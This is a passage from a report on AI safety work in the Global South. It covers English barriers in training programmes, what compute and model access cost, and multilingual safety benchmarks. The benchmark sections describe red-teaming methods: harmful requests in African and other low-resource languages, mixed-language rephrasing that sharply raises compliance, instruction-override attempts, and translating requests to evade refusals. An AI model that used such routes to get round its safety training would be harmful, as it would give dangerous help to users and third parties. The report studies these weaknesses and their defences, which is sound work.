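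Some in-person programs also rely on English. BAISH asks for "a good level of English" for its in-person course in Buenos Aires because participants study BlueDot's material at home. ML4Good taught all its spring 2026 training camps in English, including one in South Africa. It also uses English for its 2026 camps in France, so the practice isn't specific to poorer countries. But a French applicant is more likely to have had years of good English lessons than a student from a public school in rural Colombia.

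Other languages occasionally count in an applicant's favour. SPAR lists multilingual fluency among the backgrounds it welcomes, alongside biology and philosophy. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists a project that applies "activation probes" to Indonesian text. These probes look for warning signs in a model's internal values. Unlike most researchers in London, a student who reads Indonesian can check whether such a probe has flagged the right sentences.

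### Communities in other languages

IA Safety, one of the Spanish-language groups in AISafety.com's directory, *Communities*, runs educational activities and monthly meetups for Spanish speakers worldwide. The directory labels it "very active", as it does a Spanish-language Slack group for effective altruism and rationality, whose subjects include AI safety, and Sécurité de l'IA, a French-language Discord group. It doesn't show how many members IA Safety has or how many members of the French group live in Africa.

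AI Safety Brazil holds monthly meetups, study groups and public discussions, presumably in Portuguese. The Latin American network LANAIS, now apparently inactive, also operated in Portuguese. AI Safety Vietnam publishes in Vietnamese and English.

The directory lists communities, so it is a poor guide to translated courses and readings. For example, a lecturer in Dar es Salaam may well have compiled readings in Swahili for her own students without publicising them. It is also unclear how many people read the public material.

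A hackathon in Chile is one of the few cases with figures. The organisers wrote its six challenge texts in Spanish, including two based on problems from an international alignment contest. Of the participants who answered the survey, 76 percent had never heard of AI safety, and about half of all participants had not yet started university. Most understood the problems, with the possible exception of "goal misgeneralisation", in which a system learns a different goal from the one its developers intended. The organisers didn't test an English version, so the Spanish texts may not be the reason. But a reading list in English would have made it much harder to reach so many beginners.

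### Who needs a translation?

The case for translation is strongest for people who don't intend to publish research. A Brazilian official who drafts rules for buying AI systems, or a journalist who covers them, needs to understand the risks well enough to ask good questions, and can learn this entirely in Portuguese. J-PAL, a research network that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, already offers online courses in Spanish and Portuguese, described in its *Growing a global community for impact evaluation*. It runs the Portuguese course with Brazil's national school of public administration. A similar partnership would give an AI safety course an audience of officials and some of the local legitimacy that Condor Camp lacked.

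Would-be researchers have to read new papers, write for conferences and talk to mentors, nearly always in English. Work published only in Spanish is easy to overlook, and Georgetown's count of safety articles excludes anything without an English title and abstract. A course taught entirely in Spanish might encourage a student but leave her unprepared for SPAR.

Translations also go out of date. BlueDot's June 2024 alignment course ran until October and had a session that the March version lacked. By late 2026 BlueDot was advertising a technical course that takes six days or six weeks, so a volunteer who had spent months translating the 2024 curriculum would have had to start again.

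Vocabulary is another difficulty. Spanish *seguridad* and Portuguese *segurança* both mean "safety" and "security", so a translator has to add an explanation whenever an English text distinguishes an accident from an attack. Spanish writers use both *alineación* and *alineamiento* for "alignment". IA Safety's name combines the Spanish abbreviation for artificial intelligence with an English noun. Other technical fields have had the same nuisances, and a short shared glossary would solve most of them.

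A course would need more than translation to suit its new readers. In *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, one graduate calls the Global South "a structural blind spot" because discussions of strategy often assume strong institutions and reliable infrastructure. A faithful Portuguese translation would keep those assumptions, so local teachers would need to replace some of the examples, which takes more knowledge than translating them.

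The sensible choice is therefore to translate an introductory course and a few policy briefs, which would serve officials, journalists and beginners, and leave most research in English. Students who want to continue could join local reading groups, which can easily discuss English papers in the students' own language, and get help with English before they apply abroad.

Machine translation has probably weakened the objection that translation costs too much. A student can now ask a language model for a Spanish version of a paper on the day it appears, and a teacher can retranslate a revised curriculum in an afternoon. The teacher would still need to check the technical terms, and the quality is likely to be lower in languages with less text online. Translated papers also help less in live discussions or interviews, where applicants have to answer in English within seconds.

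It is unknown whether this has changed who enters the field. The clearest sign would be more successful applicants with weak English, but the programmes don't seem to publish participants' first languages or countries. BlueDot could find out with little extra work, since it already sorts participants by time zone. It could offer some Spanish speakers a group with machine-translated readings and a Spanish-speaking facilitator, assign places at random among those who wanted one, and compare how many people with and without a place finished a project.

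## Computing power and access to models

AI safety researchers in the Global South who have finished online courses still need models to study. Some questions require only an account with an AI company, others require rented processors, and a few require a developer's permission, which researchers can't buy. Reports on Africa's shortage of data centres tend not to distinguish between these needs, though they differ greatly in price.

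### Three kinds of access

The simplest kind of access is paying to query a commercial model. The researcher writes a program that sends prompts to the company's computers and saves the answers. The company charges by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. This is enough for studying how a model behaves, including what it refuses and whether its answers change with the wording. Carro and colleagues needed only this kind of access for their debates in Buenos Aires. But the researcher can't look inside the model, and the company may withdraw it before anyone repeats the study.

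The second kind is running an open-weight model on rented processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. A researcher can then read the model's internal values, change them, or retrain the model on new examples, which is called fine-tuning. The Cali team's study of whether a model guesses that its user is Colombian depended on this. The most capable models are usually closed, however, and a result from an open model may not apply to them.

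The third kind of access is privileged access, which means testing a model before release, without its safety filters, or with a view of a closed model's internals. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects from late 2022 to 2025 and found no record that any had used an unreleased model or examined the internals of a proprietary one, so their results came too late to affect a decision to release. Few university teams anywhere get such access, and developers have a reason to limit it because each additional tester increases the risk of a leak.

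A government institute doesn't guarantee access. Kenya's AI safety institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for an international test of AI agents in July 2025, but Singapore's institute ran them on its own platform. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in either of the two exercises where it had a documented role. The same is true of Canada, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation. Either country may have preferred this division of work.

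The earlier exercise tested two open-weight models in ten languages. Kenya could therefore have repeated the tests without a developer's permission, though it would have needed the prompts, the scoring tools and some rented processors.

### What a small study costs

Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group, used about 20 GPU-hours to study how much recorded speech a model needs to transcribe Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. This wasn't safety research, but fine-tuning a small language model to see whether it still refuses harmful requests could easily take about as long.

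Rental prices for GPUs vary widely. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* lists Amazon's price for a machine with Nvidia's H100 chip as $98 an hour. That is almost certainly for a machine with eight H100s, or about $12 per GPU per hour. Smaller companies often charge much less, so the example below uses $3 per GPU per hour as the low price.

Carro and colleagues' test of their models' beliefs, which took 6,000 prompts across four models, is a good guide for the query study. Suppose each prompt has 300 tokens and each answer 500, and the company charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, as Anthropic did in 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the four models.

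| Study | Amount used | Cost | Share of a $600 monthly stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, everything works first time | 20 GPU-hours | $60 to $245 | 10 to 41% |
| Fine-tuning, with failed and repeated runs | 100 GPU-hours | $300 to $1,225 | 50 to 204% |
| 6,000 prompts, short answers | 4.8 million tokens | $50 | 8% |
| 6,000 prompts, 5,000 tokens of reasoning and answer each | 31.8 million tokens | $455 | 76% |

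These examples use 2025 prices, and a newer model may cost more or less. The second and fourth rows are probably closer to real research, since experiments fail and many current models write long reasoning before they answer.

The same question tends to cost more in less common languages because companies' software splits the words into more tokens. If a language needed three times as many tokens as English, the $50 study would cost $150.

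Costs rise much faster for models too large for one GPU. At $98 an hour, a hundred hours on Amazon's eight-GPU machine would cost $9,800, more than 16 months of the AISAR stipend. By contrast, GPT-2, the old model that WhiteBox's trainees studied, runs on an ordinary laptop.

### Where the processors are

Africa has about 18 percent of the world's people and 0.6 percent of its data-centre capacity, according to Capital FM, a Kenyan broadcaster, and Baker McKenzie's *The megawatt and the token* (2026). Both attribute the figures to the Africa Data Centres Association, a trade body, and the World Economic Forum.

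The 0.6 percent figure comes from the association's 2026 economic report, which puts Africa's active capacity at 360 megawatts, according to *Africa's data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push* (Mzekandaba, 2026). The article gives the world total as 5.5 gigawatts, which would make Africa's share 6.5 percent. The total was probably meant to be 55 gigawatts, which would make the share 0.65 percent. The population figure comes from *How shared digital infrastructure can bridge the gap in Africa* (World Economic Forum, 2025), which gives Africa's share of capacity only as "less than 1%".

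According to World Bank data from June 2025, Sub-Saharan Africa has 16 percent of the world's people but only 1 percent of the capacity in data centres that rent out space, and none of the 500 fastest supercomputers. Brazil has nine of those supercomputers, India six and Thailand two, but rich countries have 97 percent of the list's combined computing power.

Data-centre capacity is a poor measure of AI computing, though, because it includes electricity for other uses, such as bank records and video streaming. For a University of Oxford census, researchers checked 225 "cloud regions", clusters of data centres where nine large companies rent out computers, and found AI processors in 132, spread over 33 countries. Brazil was the only one in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

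The census shows whether a place has a type of chip but not how many, as the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains. It also leaves out university machines and small local companies. An earlier version, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024), separated countries with chips suited to training models from those with chips better suited to running them, and called a third group the "Compute Desert".

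### Do only 5 percent of African researchers have enough?

Another commonly cited figure is that only 5 percent of Africa's AI talent has the computing power it needs. It comes from *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024), which analysed usage by 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an African network that Lee founded. One percent had GPUs at their workplace and 4 percent paid for them online, mostly with credits or investors' money. The other 95 percent used laptops without GPUs or Google Colab, which offers limited free use of GPUs.

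The figure covers only Zindi's members, many of whom may be students or hobbyists, and measures what they used, which may differ from what they needed. Someone using Colab can already do a small interpretability exercise. Tsado's organisation also promotes African computing clusters, so he has an interest in the result.

Tsado and Lee probably overstate the price of renting as well. They say $1,000 a month buys about two hours a day on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, which works out to about $17 an hour. Elsewhere they say $5,000 a month buys five hours a day, or $33 an hour, which is close to what Amazon then charged for a machine with eight A100s.

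Academics elsewhere are short of GPUs too. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Four GPUs are far more than most Zindi members have, but the figures suggest that the largest gap is between universities of any kind and AI companies.

### Renting from abroad, and what still gets in the way

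A researcher in Kampala doesn't need a GPU in Uganda because she can rent one in Johannesburg or Virginia, and a delay of a fraction of a second makes no difference to a job that runs overnight. According to the World Bank, American companies supply 87 percent of the world's cloud-computing exports. The processors' location matters more to governments that want to regulate them, as Abungu and colleagues proposed for India, and for products that must respond instantly.

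Researchers who rent computing power abroad still face smaller problems. Companies usually set prices in dollars, so if the local currency loses a fifth of its value against the dollar, the bill in local currency rises by a quarter. Many companies also ask for an international payment card, which a student may not have. Nobody seems to have measured how often this stops a researcher. A local group with a suitable card could easily pay on members' behalf.

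Internet connections are a better-documented obstacle. In *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025), a survey in five countries, over a third of respondents cited unreliable or expensive internet as a barrier to AI courses and material. GSMA's *Bridging the new digital divide* adds that Africa relies on only a handful of undersea cables, so a fault can disrupt service widely. Blackouts occur daily in much of West and Central Africa, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026). This is a reason to rent computing power abroad, because a job on a foreign server keeps running during a local blackout.

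Data rules affect fewer safety studies. More than 40 African countries have data-protection laws or authorities, and some of these laws limit where people may store personal records. These limits could apply to a study of hospital notes but probably not to one that uses public test questions.

AI companies can also exclude whole countries. OpenAI, for example, gives research credits only to people in countries where it sells access to its models. Researchers elsewhere can often download an open-weight model instead.

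### Free credits, and who has received them

Several developers give researchers free use of their models. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits through its *Researcher Access Program* and is particularly interested in applicants with little money. That would pay for about 20 of the short query studies above, or two of the long ones. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the credits last 12 months and applicants need a current affiliation with a university, research organisation or non-profit that does research. A volunteer group that hasn't registered as an organisation may not qualify. The credits work only on public models, so they don't provide privileged access.

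In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) found ten such programmes for academics and non-profits that were open on 19 September 2026. Half excluded some applicants by type of institution, and six didn't state how long access would last. North American universities, a university consortium and a US agency ran four of the ten, so someone in Nairobi probably has fewer than ten to choose from.

Some newer programmes offer accounts instead of credits. In July 2026, OpenAI announced free ChatGPT access for 100,000 researchers, starting with 10,000 at a limited number of universities (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026)). An account helps researchers read papers and write code, but it is poorly suited to sending a model 6,000 test questions.

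African teams have received credits mostly for language benchmarks. Masakhane, the network for African language technology, used OpenAI credits for Uhura, a test of scientific knowledge and truthfulness in six languages. Masakhane's AfroBench, which covers 64 languages, relied on support from OpenAI and Google. IrokoBench needed five sources of support. Lelapa AI in South Africa trained a small model, InkubaLM, on eight GPUs that Microsoft provided free.

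None of these programmes renews automatically. A team that wants to test next year's models has to apply again, often to the company whose models it has just criticised. Uhura tested OpenAI's models with credits from OpenAI, where several of the researchers worked. There is no evidence that this changed the findings, but a team in that position has a reason to soften its criticism.

Adan and colleagues conclude that teams that designed their own tests were still only partly independent at most if someone else controlled the computing. They acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also treat a charity's grant as under the team's control, but not a company's credits. That distinction is fair during a project, because a company can withdraw credits halfway through. Once the project ends,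 though, Sunbird depends on the Hewlett Foundation's goodwill much as Masakhane depends on OpenAI's.

### Public computing and LatamGPT

Public money for computing mostly goes to businesses. South Korea has given start-ups vouchers worth up to $33,000 for local cloud services. The United Nations Development Programme offered credits and mentoring to 120 African ventures from October 2025 to March 2026 (UNDP's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Application* (2025)). India subsidises AI infrastructure, Brazil has pledged $4 billion, and the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa leads a $500 million project to build five African data centres, according to TechRepublic's *Global Divide*. His company, Cassava, has agreed to supply GPU time for Zindi's work (ITWeb Africa's *Cassava, Zindi team up on African AI innovation*), but Adan and colleagues found no documented Cassava programme for researchers.

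A safety group could apply to some of these schemes, but the World Bank warns that strict entry rules tend to favour prestigious universities and established start-ups. Buying a GPU would make little sense for a small group. A leading chip costs $30,000 to $40,000, while $30,000 would rent a GPU for 10,000 hours at $3 an hour, or about 14 months of continuous use. A shared regional cluster could be cheaper than renting if enough people used it, but it would need reliable power and staff.

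LatamGPT is the main attempt to build a model for Latin America. CENIA, Chile's national AI centre, coordinates it, and the University of Tarapacá in northern Chile hosts the computing. The developers trained it on text in Spanish, Portuguese and Indigenous languages. They don't appear to have published any systematic safety tests.

An open model like this could still be useful for safety research. The Cali team, for example, could compare how LatamGPT and Qwen, the Chinese model they studied, treat Colombian users. LatamGPT would be less useful for studying the dangerous abilities of the most advanced systems, which it isn't meant to match. A funder interested only in safety research would get more from renting GPUs to study existing models.

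### Processors or salaries?

Salaries probably limit most of the groups covered here more than computing power does. At $3 an hour, 100 GPU-hours would cost $300, a twelfth of what an AISAR scholar receives over six months. The Cape Town fellowship budgeted 23 times as much for stipends as for computing, though it also had donated GPU time.

In a similar case from medical research, a Barcelona team tested an AI system on fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries, using one ordinary graphics card. The African co-authors collected images, and the Barcelona team analyzed them. A hospital in Kampala could have afforded the card, but it would also have needed someone with the time and training to use it. The World Economic Forum (2025) says that in larger investments, too, shrinking training budgets leave GPUs underused.

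Low spending on computing power may reflect small budgets rather than little need. A student with no budget will choose a question she can study on a laptop, and her paper won't mention the experiment she gave up on. Anyone who wants to retrain a large model or run hundreds of long agent tests will quickly run short of computing power. A programme could test this by giving a random half of its scholars an extra $1,000 in GPU time and comparing the projects the two groups choose.

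Small groups would still do better to pay people before renting GPUs. AI Safety East Africa asked for $5,000. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would rent more than 1,600 GPU-hours, enough for about 80 studies the size of Sunbird's, but it would pay one researcher at AISAR's rate for only eight months.

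## Testing whether models are safe in languages other than English

Asking a model harmful questions in Yoruba or Bengali and recording its answers is one of the cheapest kinds of safety research. Doing it well requires speaking the language, so it is an obvious speciality for researchers in the Global South. Early tests found that models were much less safe in other languages than in English. Results for models from 2026 are more mixed, and the size of the gap depends partly on who writes the questions.

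### Why safety training may not carry over

A language model learns most of its languages in the first stage of training, from an enormous collection of text. Developers teach it to refuse harmful requests later, with far fewer examples. Those examples are mostly in English, according to *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026). A model can therefore learn to write good Swahili while seeing hardly any refusals in Swahili. It will still refuse harmful requests in Swahili if it has learned a general idea of what a harmful request is, but it may not if it has partly learned to react to certain English words.

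Text that mixes two languages can cause similar trouble. Many people in India and Africa switch between English and another language within a sentence, and safety training probably includes few sentences like that.

A model may also misunderstand a question, in which case it may neither refuse nor help. Companies' software splits text in Ge'ez, the script used for Amharic, into tokens much less efficiently than text in the Latin alphabet.

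In *All Languages Matter* (2023), ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to about 1 percent of prompts in English and 16 percent in other languages. That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

### How much of the research covers only English

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers mentioning safety that appeared at the main language-technology conferences and workshops from 2020 to 2024. It excluded 28 percent as irrelevant. According to its yearly counts for the rest, 169 of 218 papers, or 78 percent, covered only English. A separate count of safety datasets, cited in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), found almost the same share, with 113 of 144 in English alone.

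Yong and colleagues describe a growing gap between English-only safety papers and those covering other languages. The gap has grown in absolute terms, with English-only papers outnumbering the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. But the English-only share only rose from 76 percent in 2023 to 77 percent in 2024, so work on other languages grew about as fast as the field, which is expanding quickly. The English-only share is probably higher at general machine-learning conferences, because the conferences in the study are unusually diverse in language.

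Papers also tend to study languages other than English in large groups. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of work on African and other low-resource languages, similarly criticizes earlier surveys for putting all African languages into one "low-resource" category. The term means that a language has little digital text, not that it has few speakers. Bengali usually counts as low-resource, though it has about 230 million native speakers.

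### How researchers build a test

A multilingual safety benchmark starts with a list of harmful requests. Researchers can translate an existing English list or ask native speakers to write a new one. Of the 37 safety and general-ability benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, eight used only prompts written by native speakers, two used only translations, and most combined methods. Only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focused on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten general-ability benchmarks.

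Native speakers then check the wording, because a correct translation can still spoil a test. One multilingual test included a request for help getting round the copyright on a T. S. Eliot poem. The Cantonese reviewers worked in Canada, where his copyright had expired in 2016, so there was nothing wrong with helping. A good benchmark also includes harmless questions that look suspicious. Without them, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

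The last step is to label the answers. Native speakers are the most reliable labellers, but a large benchmark produces hundreds of thousands of answers, so researchers usually have another language model label most of them and compare a sample of its labels with human ones.

Suppose a team puts the same 100 harmful requests to a model in English and in a second language.

| | Refuses | Gives harmful help | Misses the point |
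|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90 | 6 | 4 |
| Second language | 70 | 8 | 22 |

The refusal gap is 90 − 70 = 20 percentage points, but the gap in harmful answers is only 8 − 6 = 2 points, and most of the missing refusals are cases where the model didn't understand the prompt. With 100 prompts per language, the margin of error is about 11 points for the refusal gap and 7 for the harmful-answer gap, so the 2-point difference could easily be due to chance. The team would need more than 1,200 prompts per language to measure that difference to within 2 points.

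Labelling errors can matter even more. If the judge missed half of the harmful answers in the second language and none in English, the true number would be 16, and the gap would be 10 points.

### Seven African languages

The best current evidence on African languages comes from *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested models in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yoruba and isiXhosa. It used translated requests from an English benchmark, versions of the same requests adapted to African settings, and 343 new requests that people in Nigeria wrote about local harms such as election disinformation and religious scams. GPT-4.1 labelled each answer as a refusal, a harmful answer or a "deflection", an answer that missed the point.

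| Model | Refusals, English | Refusals, African languages | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 80% | 11% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 63% | 9% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 54% | 2% | 2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 79% | 78% | 18% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 83% | 6% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 43% | 14% | 33% |
| Average of 16 models | 78% | 63% | 16% | 17% |

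On average, models refused 15 percentage points less often in African languages than in English, but deflections account for 14 of those points. Opus 4.8 showed almost no refusal gap, while Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model from the same company, gave harmful answers more than twice as often in African languages as in English. A Lagos start-up building a chatbot on a tight budget may well choose Haiku 4.5.

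The results also depend on the type of prompt. The paper reports figures for nine models by language and prompt set, and averaging those figures gives the following shares of harmful answers.

| Prompts | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Translated from the English benchmark | 6% | 15% |
| Same requests, adapted to African settings | 17% | 20% |
| Written in Nigeria, then translated | 22% | 20% |

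Akinode and colleagues conclude that translated benchmarks underestimate the risk, because models fail more often on locally grounded prompts. The averages support that, but they also show that the difference between languages nearly disappears once the prompts have an African setting. Even in English, models are more likely to help with cheating in a Ugandan exam than in exams in general. One possible reason is that the English benchmark is widely used, so developers may have trained models on its requests or similar ones. In that case, the 6 percent would understate how often models fail in English.

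There are other explanations. The adapted prompts contain more detail than the originals, so the two sets aren't equivalent. For the Nigerian set, the team removed requests that GPT-5.2 easily refused, which may have made the English versions in particular harder.

The labels are the weakest part of the study. Three native speakers of each of six languages labelled answers from five models to the same 50 prompts. GPT-4.1 agreed with their majority view 65 percent of the time, ranging from 57 percent in Amharic to 80 percent in Swahili. Two newer judges, one of them Claude Opus 5, did only slightly better. The native speakers rated 33 percent of the answers harmful, while GPT-4.1 rated about 18 percent of the same five models' answers to all the prompts harmful. The 50 prompts may have been harder than average, but GPT-4.1 may also have overlooked many harmful answers. Since nobody checked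 the English answers in the same way, the 1-point average gap in harmful answers could be much too small.

### The joint government test

Kenya's AI safety institute took part in an earlier test with government bodies from Asia, Europe, Canada and Australia. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) dates the test to February 2025. The group translated about 700 prompts into nine languages, including Swahili, and gave them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to override a model's instructions.

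In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, human reviewers found an average of 85 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 74 percent of the other's. Every language was within about 10 to 15 percent of English. In Swahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of the attempts to override its instructions, and the two models differed by up to 31 points in some categories. Privacy results were worse in English than in several other languages.

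The Kenyan reviewers' notes are more informative than the averages. The reviewers found answers that repeated the question, switched into English, or gave part of the harmful information before refusing. In one case, a model said it wouldn't reveal a secret word and then revealed it. A program that looks for an apology at the start of a response would count this answer as a refusal.

Both models are now old, most results come from a single run, and each language had only a few reviewers. The exercise did give the institutes a shared procedure they could repeat on current models.

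### Goiás: which groups does a model protect?

In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil built MiJaBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model refuses to write hateful text about one group but agrees to write it about another. A single score for "hate speech" would hide that difference.

It contains 43,961 prompts in English and Portuguese about 16 groups, with about 2,000 prompts per group in each language. The team started from existing collections of hateful statements in each language, because an insult in American English may mean nothing in Brazil. A language model then turned the statements into disguised requests. The team gave these requests to 14 models, and three other models voted on whether each answer was safe. The majority vote agreed with human experts on 90.5 percent of a sample of 2,112 answers, a much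 higher rate than that of the judges of African-language answers.

The share of safe answers from a single model varied by up to 42 percent depending on the group. In English, models protected Black people 12 points better than the average group, and disabled people 8 points worse. In Portuguese, the order was similar but the differences were smaller, at 5 points above average and 4 below. Brito and colleagues suggest that models have learned from American public debate, in which some groups get far more attention than others, and that this affects their Portuguese answers less.

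That is plausible, but the Portuguese prompts come from a different collection than the English ones, with a different set of groups, so the difference in prompts could explain some of the narrowing.

Larger models tended to be safer on average but also more uneven across groups of people. Qwen's overall share of safe answers rose from 2 percent in its 1.7-billion-parameter version to 16 percent in its 32-billion-parameter version. In the larger version, the share was 31 percent for Black people but only 7 or 8 percent for people with disabilities. Some of this increase in unevenness was bound to happen as the average rose because, as Brito and colleagues acknowledge, a model that fails nearly every time can't be very uneven.

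As a possible remedy, they also trained a small Llama model to prefer refusals, using pairs of answers in which one was harmful and the other a refusal. They left out every example about Native Americans, but the model's share of safe answers about Native Americans still rose from 32 to 73 percent. This suggests that a small model can learn a fairly general rule against hateful requests. But the benchmark has no harmless prompts, so the model may also have started refusing ordinary questions about Native American history. The models tested are also dated (the two commercial ones were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash), and nobody seems to have repeated the test on models from 2026.

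### Kharagpur: mixed languages and a cheap repair

*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) brings together four earlier studies by the three researchers and other colleagues. Banerjee and Mukherjee work at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur.

In one study, models complied with about 9 percent of harmful requests in plain English and about 69 percent when the researchers rephrased them in a mixture of languages. In some Arabic and Hindi cases, the rate exceeded 90 percent. The researchers examined the models' internal workings and found that, in mixed text, the models gave less weight to words that signalled danger and more to the harmless words around them. Restoring that weight recovered about 80 percent of the lost safety. If that applies to the averages, the rate for mixed-language requests would fall from 69 percent to about 21 percent,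 still more than double the English rate.

Akinode and colleagues, by contrast, found that the average share of harmful answers fell by between 1 and 8 points in all six models they tested when they mixed English into their African-language prompts. The models also understood more. But they used different languages and models from the study behind the 69 percent figure, and they compared mixed prompts with prompts in a single African language, not in English. Newer models may also cope better with mixed text. The 69 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to current models until someone runs both studies' prompts on the same ones.

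Another of the Kharagpur studies tested a remedy that changes only about 3 percent of a model's parameters. It used open models and 3,150 prompts in ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The researchers worked with "attention heads", the components of a language model that determine which earlier words affect the next one. They identified the few heads most responsible for harmful answers in each language and adjusted only those. Safety improved in all ten languages, and the models did about as well as before on general tests.

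A university can afford this method because it doesn't require retraining the whole model. A team in Kharagpur can use it to repair its own copy of Llama, but for a closed model the team can only publish the method and hope that the developer uses it.

The other two studies show why testing refusals isn't enough. In one, smaller models that scored well on standard measures of toxicity still gave answers about religion, migration or politics that local reviewers found insulting or one-sided. In the other, researchers used English to correct facts in a model, and the corrections often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. A developer that fixes dangerous medical advice in English should check whether the model still gives the old advice in Tamil.

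### Is this where researchers in these regions can contribute most?

Native knowledge of a language helps in testing. The Kenyan reviewers noticed failures that an automatic judge would miss, and the Goiás team chose Portuguese material because translated insults wouldn't work. But tests that draw on this knowledge need funding. According to Mustafa and Wu, the languages with the most tests by native authors, such as Arabic, Indonesian and Bengali, tend to be those where institutions have invested in the work.

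Akinode and colleagues paid $0.50 for each prompt that a native speaker corrected, $0.40 for each mixed-language prompt and $0.20 for each answer reviewed. At those rates, the language work for all seven languages would have cost only about $4,100, assuming each reviewer was paid separately. That excludes the researchers' salaries, the Nigerian writers' pay and the use of the models, for which the team had credits from several AI companies.

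The results also matter outside these regions, because someone in Europe can use a free tool to translate a request into Yoruba and the answer back. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, discusses this weakness in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief about weapons of mass destruction and serious cyberattacks. Multilingual testing can therefore count as AI safety in both the narrow and the broad sense.

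The large developers may close much of the gap themselves. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 9 percent of the African-language prompts, compared with 24 percent for the older GPT-4o. A student who spends a year showing that a model is unsafe in Hausa may therefore find that the next version has fixed the problem. Companies also publish on the subject, as Cohere researchers did in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025). Three of those researchers also worked on Yong's survey.

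But a developer can't know that it has closed the gap without a good test in Hausa. Haiku 4.5 shows that progress in a company's best model doesn't always reach its cheaper ones. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 leading models whose developers had published a report. Twenty supported many languages, but only five reports described safety training and adversarial testing in more than one language. Tests are likely to stay useful for longer than any one result, provided researchers keep some prompts private so developers can't train on them.

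The risk of poorly translated tests is a reason to involve local researchers, who are best placed to write better ones. It also counts against the easiest approach, in which a team runs a list of English test prompts through translation software and has another model grade the answers. If the grading model is as unreliable as those used in Amharic, the study could report a safety gap that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

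The most serious objection to this speciality is that it could confine people to local topics. If funders and supervisors expect a Nigerian student to work on Nigerian languages, she may never get to study deception or the control of advanced systems. The papers on debate from Buenos Aires and on long tasks from Cape Town are among the most ambitious from these regions, and they had nothing to do with local languages. Non-English work may also be slightly less prestigious. In Yong's survey, 25 percent of papers on a single language other than English appeared in workshops, compared with 17 percent of English-only papers.

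The projects also differ in who gets the credit. *TukaBench* lists author affiliations at Mila and McGill University in Montreal and at Microsoft, while freelancers in Africa did much of the language work. Singapore's institute ran the joint test and analysed the results, and Kenya reviewed the Swahili answers. By contrast, the Goiás team designed, ran and published its own study. Only this last arrangement reliably gives local researchers the publication and experience they need for their next job.

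The evidence therefore supports multilingual testing as a good first project for a small group, but it doesn't show that these researchers contribute more here than they would on other topics. The work is most valuable when it uses language to study a general problem: whether a model trained to behave well will still do so in situations its developers didn't foresee. Testing a model with harmful requests in Igbo is an inexpensive, harmless way to study this problem, and the remedies from Goiás and Kharagpur both start from it. Training experiments of this kind are still rare, according to *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, so a team in Enugu or Recife would have few competitors.

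## The African agenda for AI safety, and whether priorities differ

Multilingual testing appeals both to people who fear catastrophe and to people who work on fraud or discrimination. On most other subjects, researchers have to choose between these concerns, and several African organisations argue that the international agenda reflects the wrong choice for their continent. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, a white paper that the Global Center on AI Governance published in August 2025, states their position most fully. The centre's Samuel Segun led its 25 authors, who came from several institutions.

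### The risks in the white paper

Segun and his co-authors define AI safety broadly, as a field concerned with significant threats from AI to people's security and the environment. They illustrate three groups of risks from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* with mostly African cases.

| Group | Risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Surveillance, election interference, manipulation of opinion, foreign influence, military use, cybercrime, abuse of women and girls | Ugandan police said facial-recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects |
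| Malfunction | Unreliable answers, bias | Meta's moderation software missed hate speech in Ethiopia during the Tigray war |
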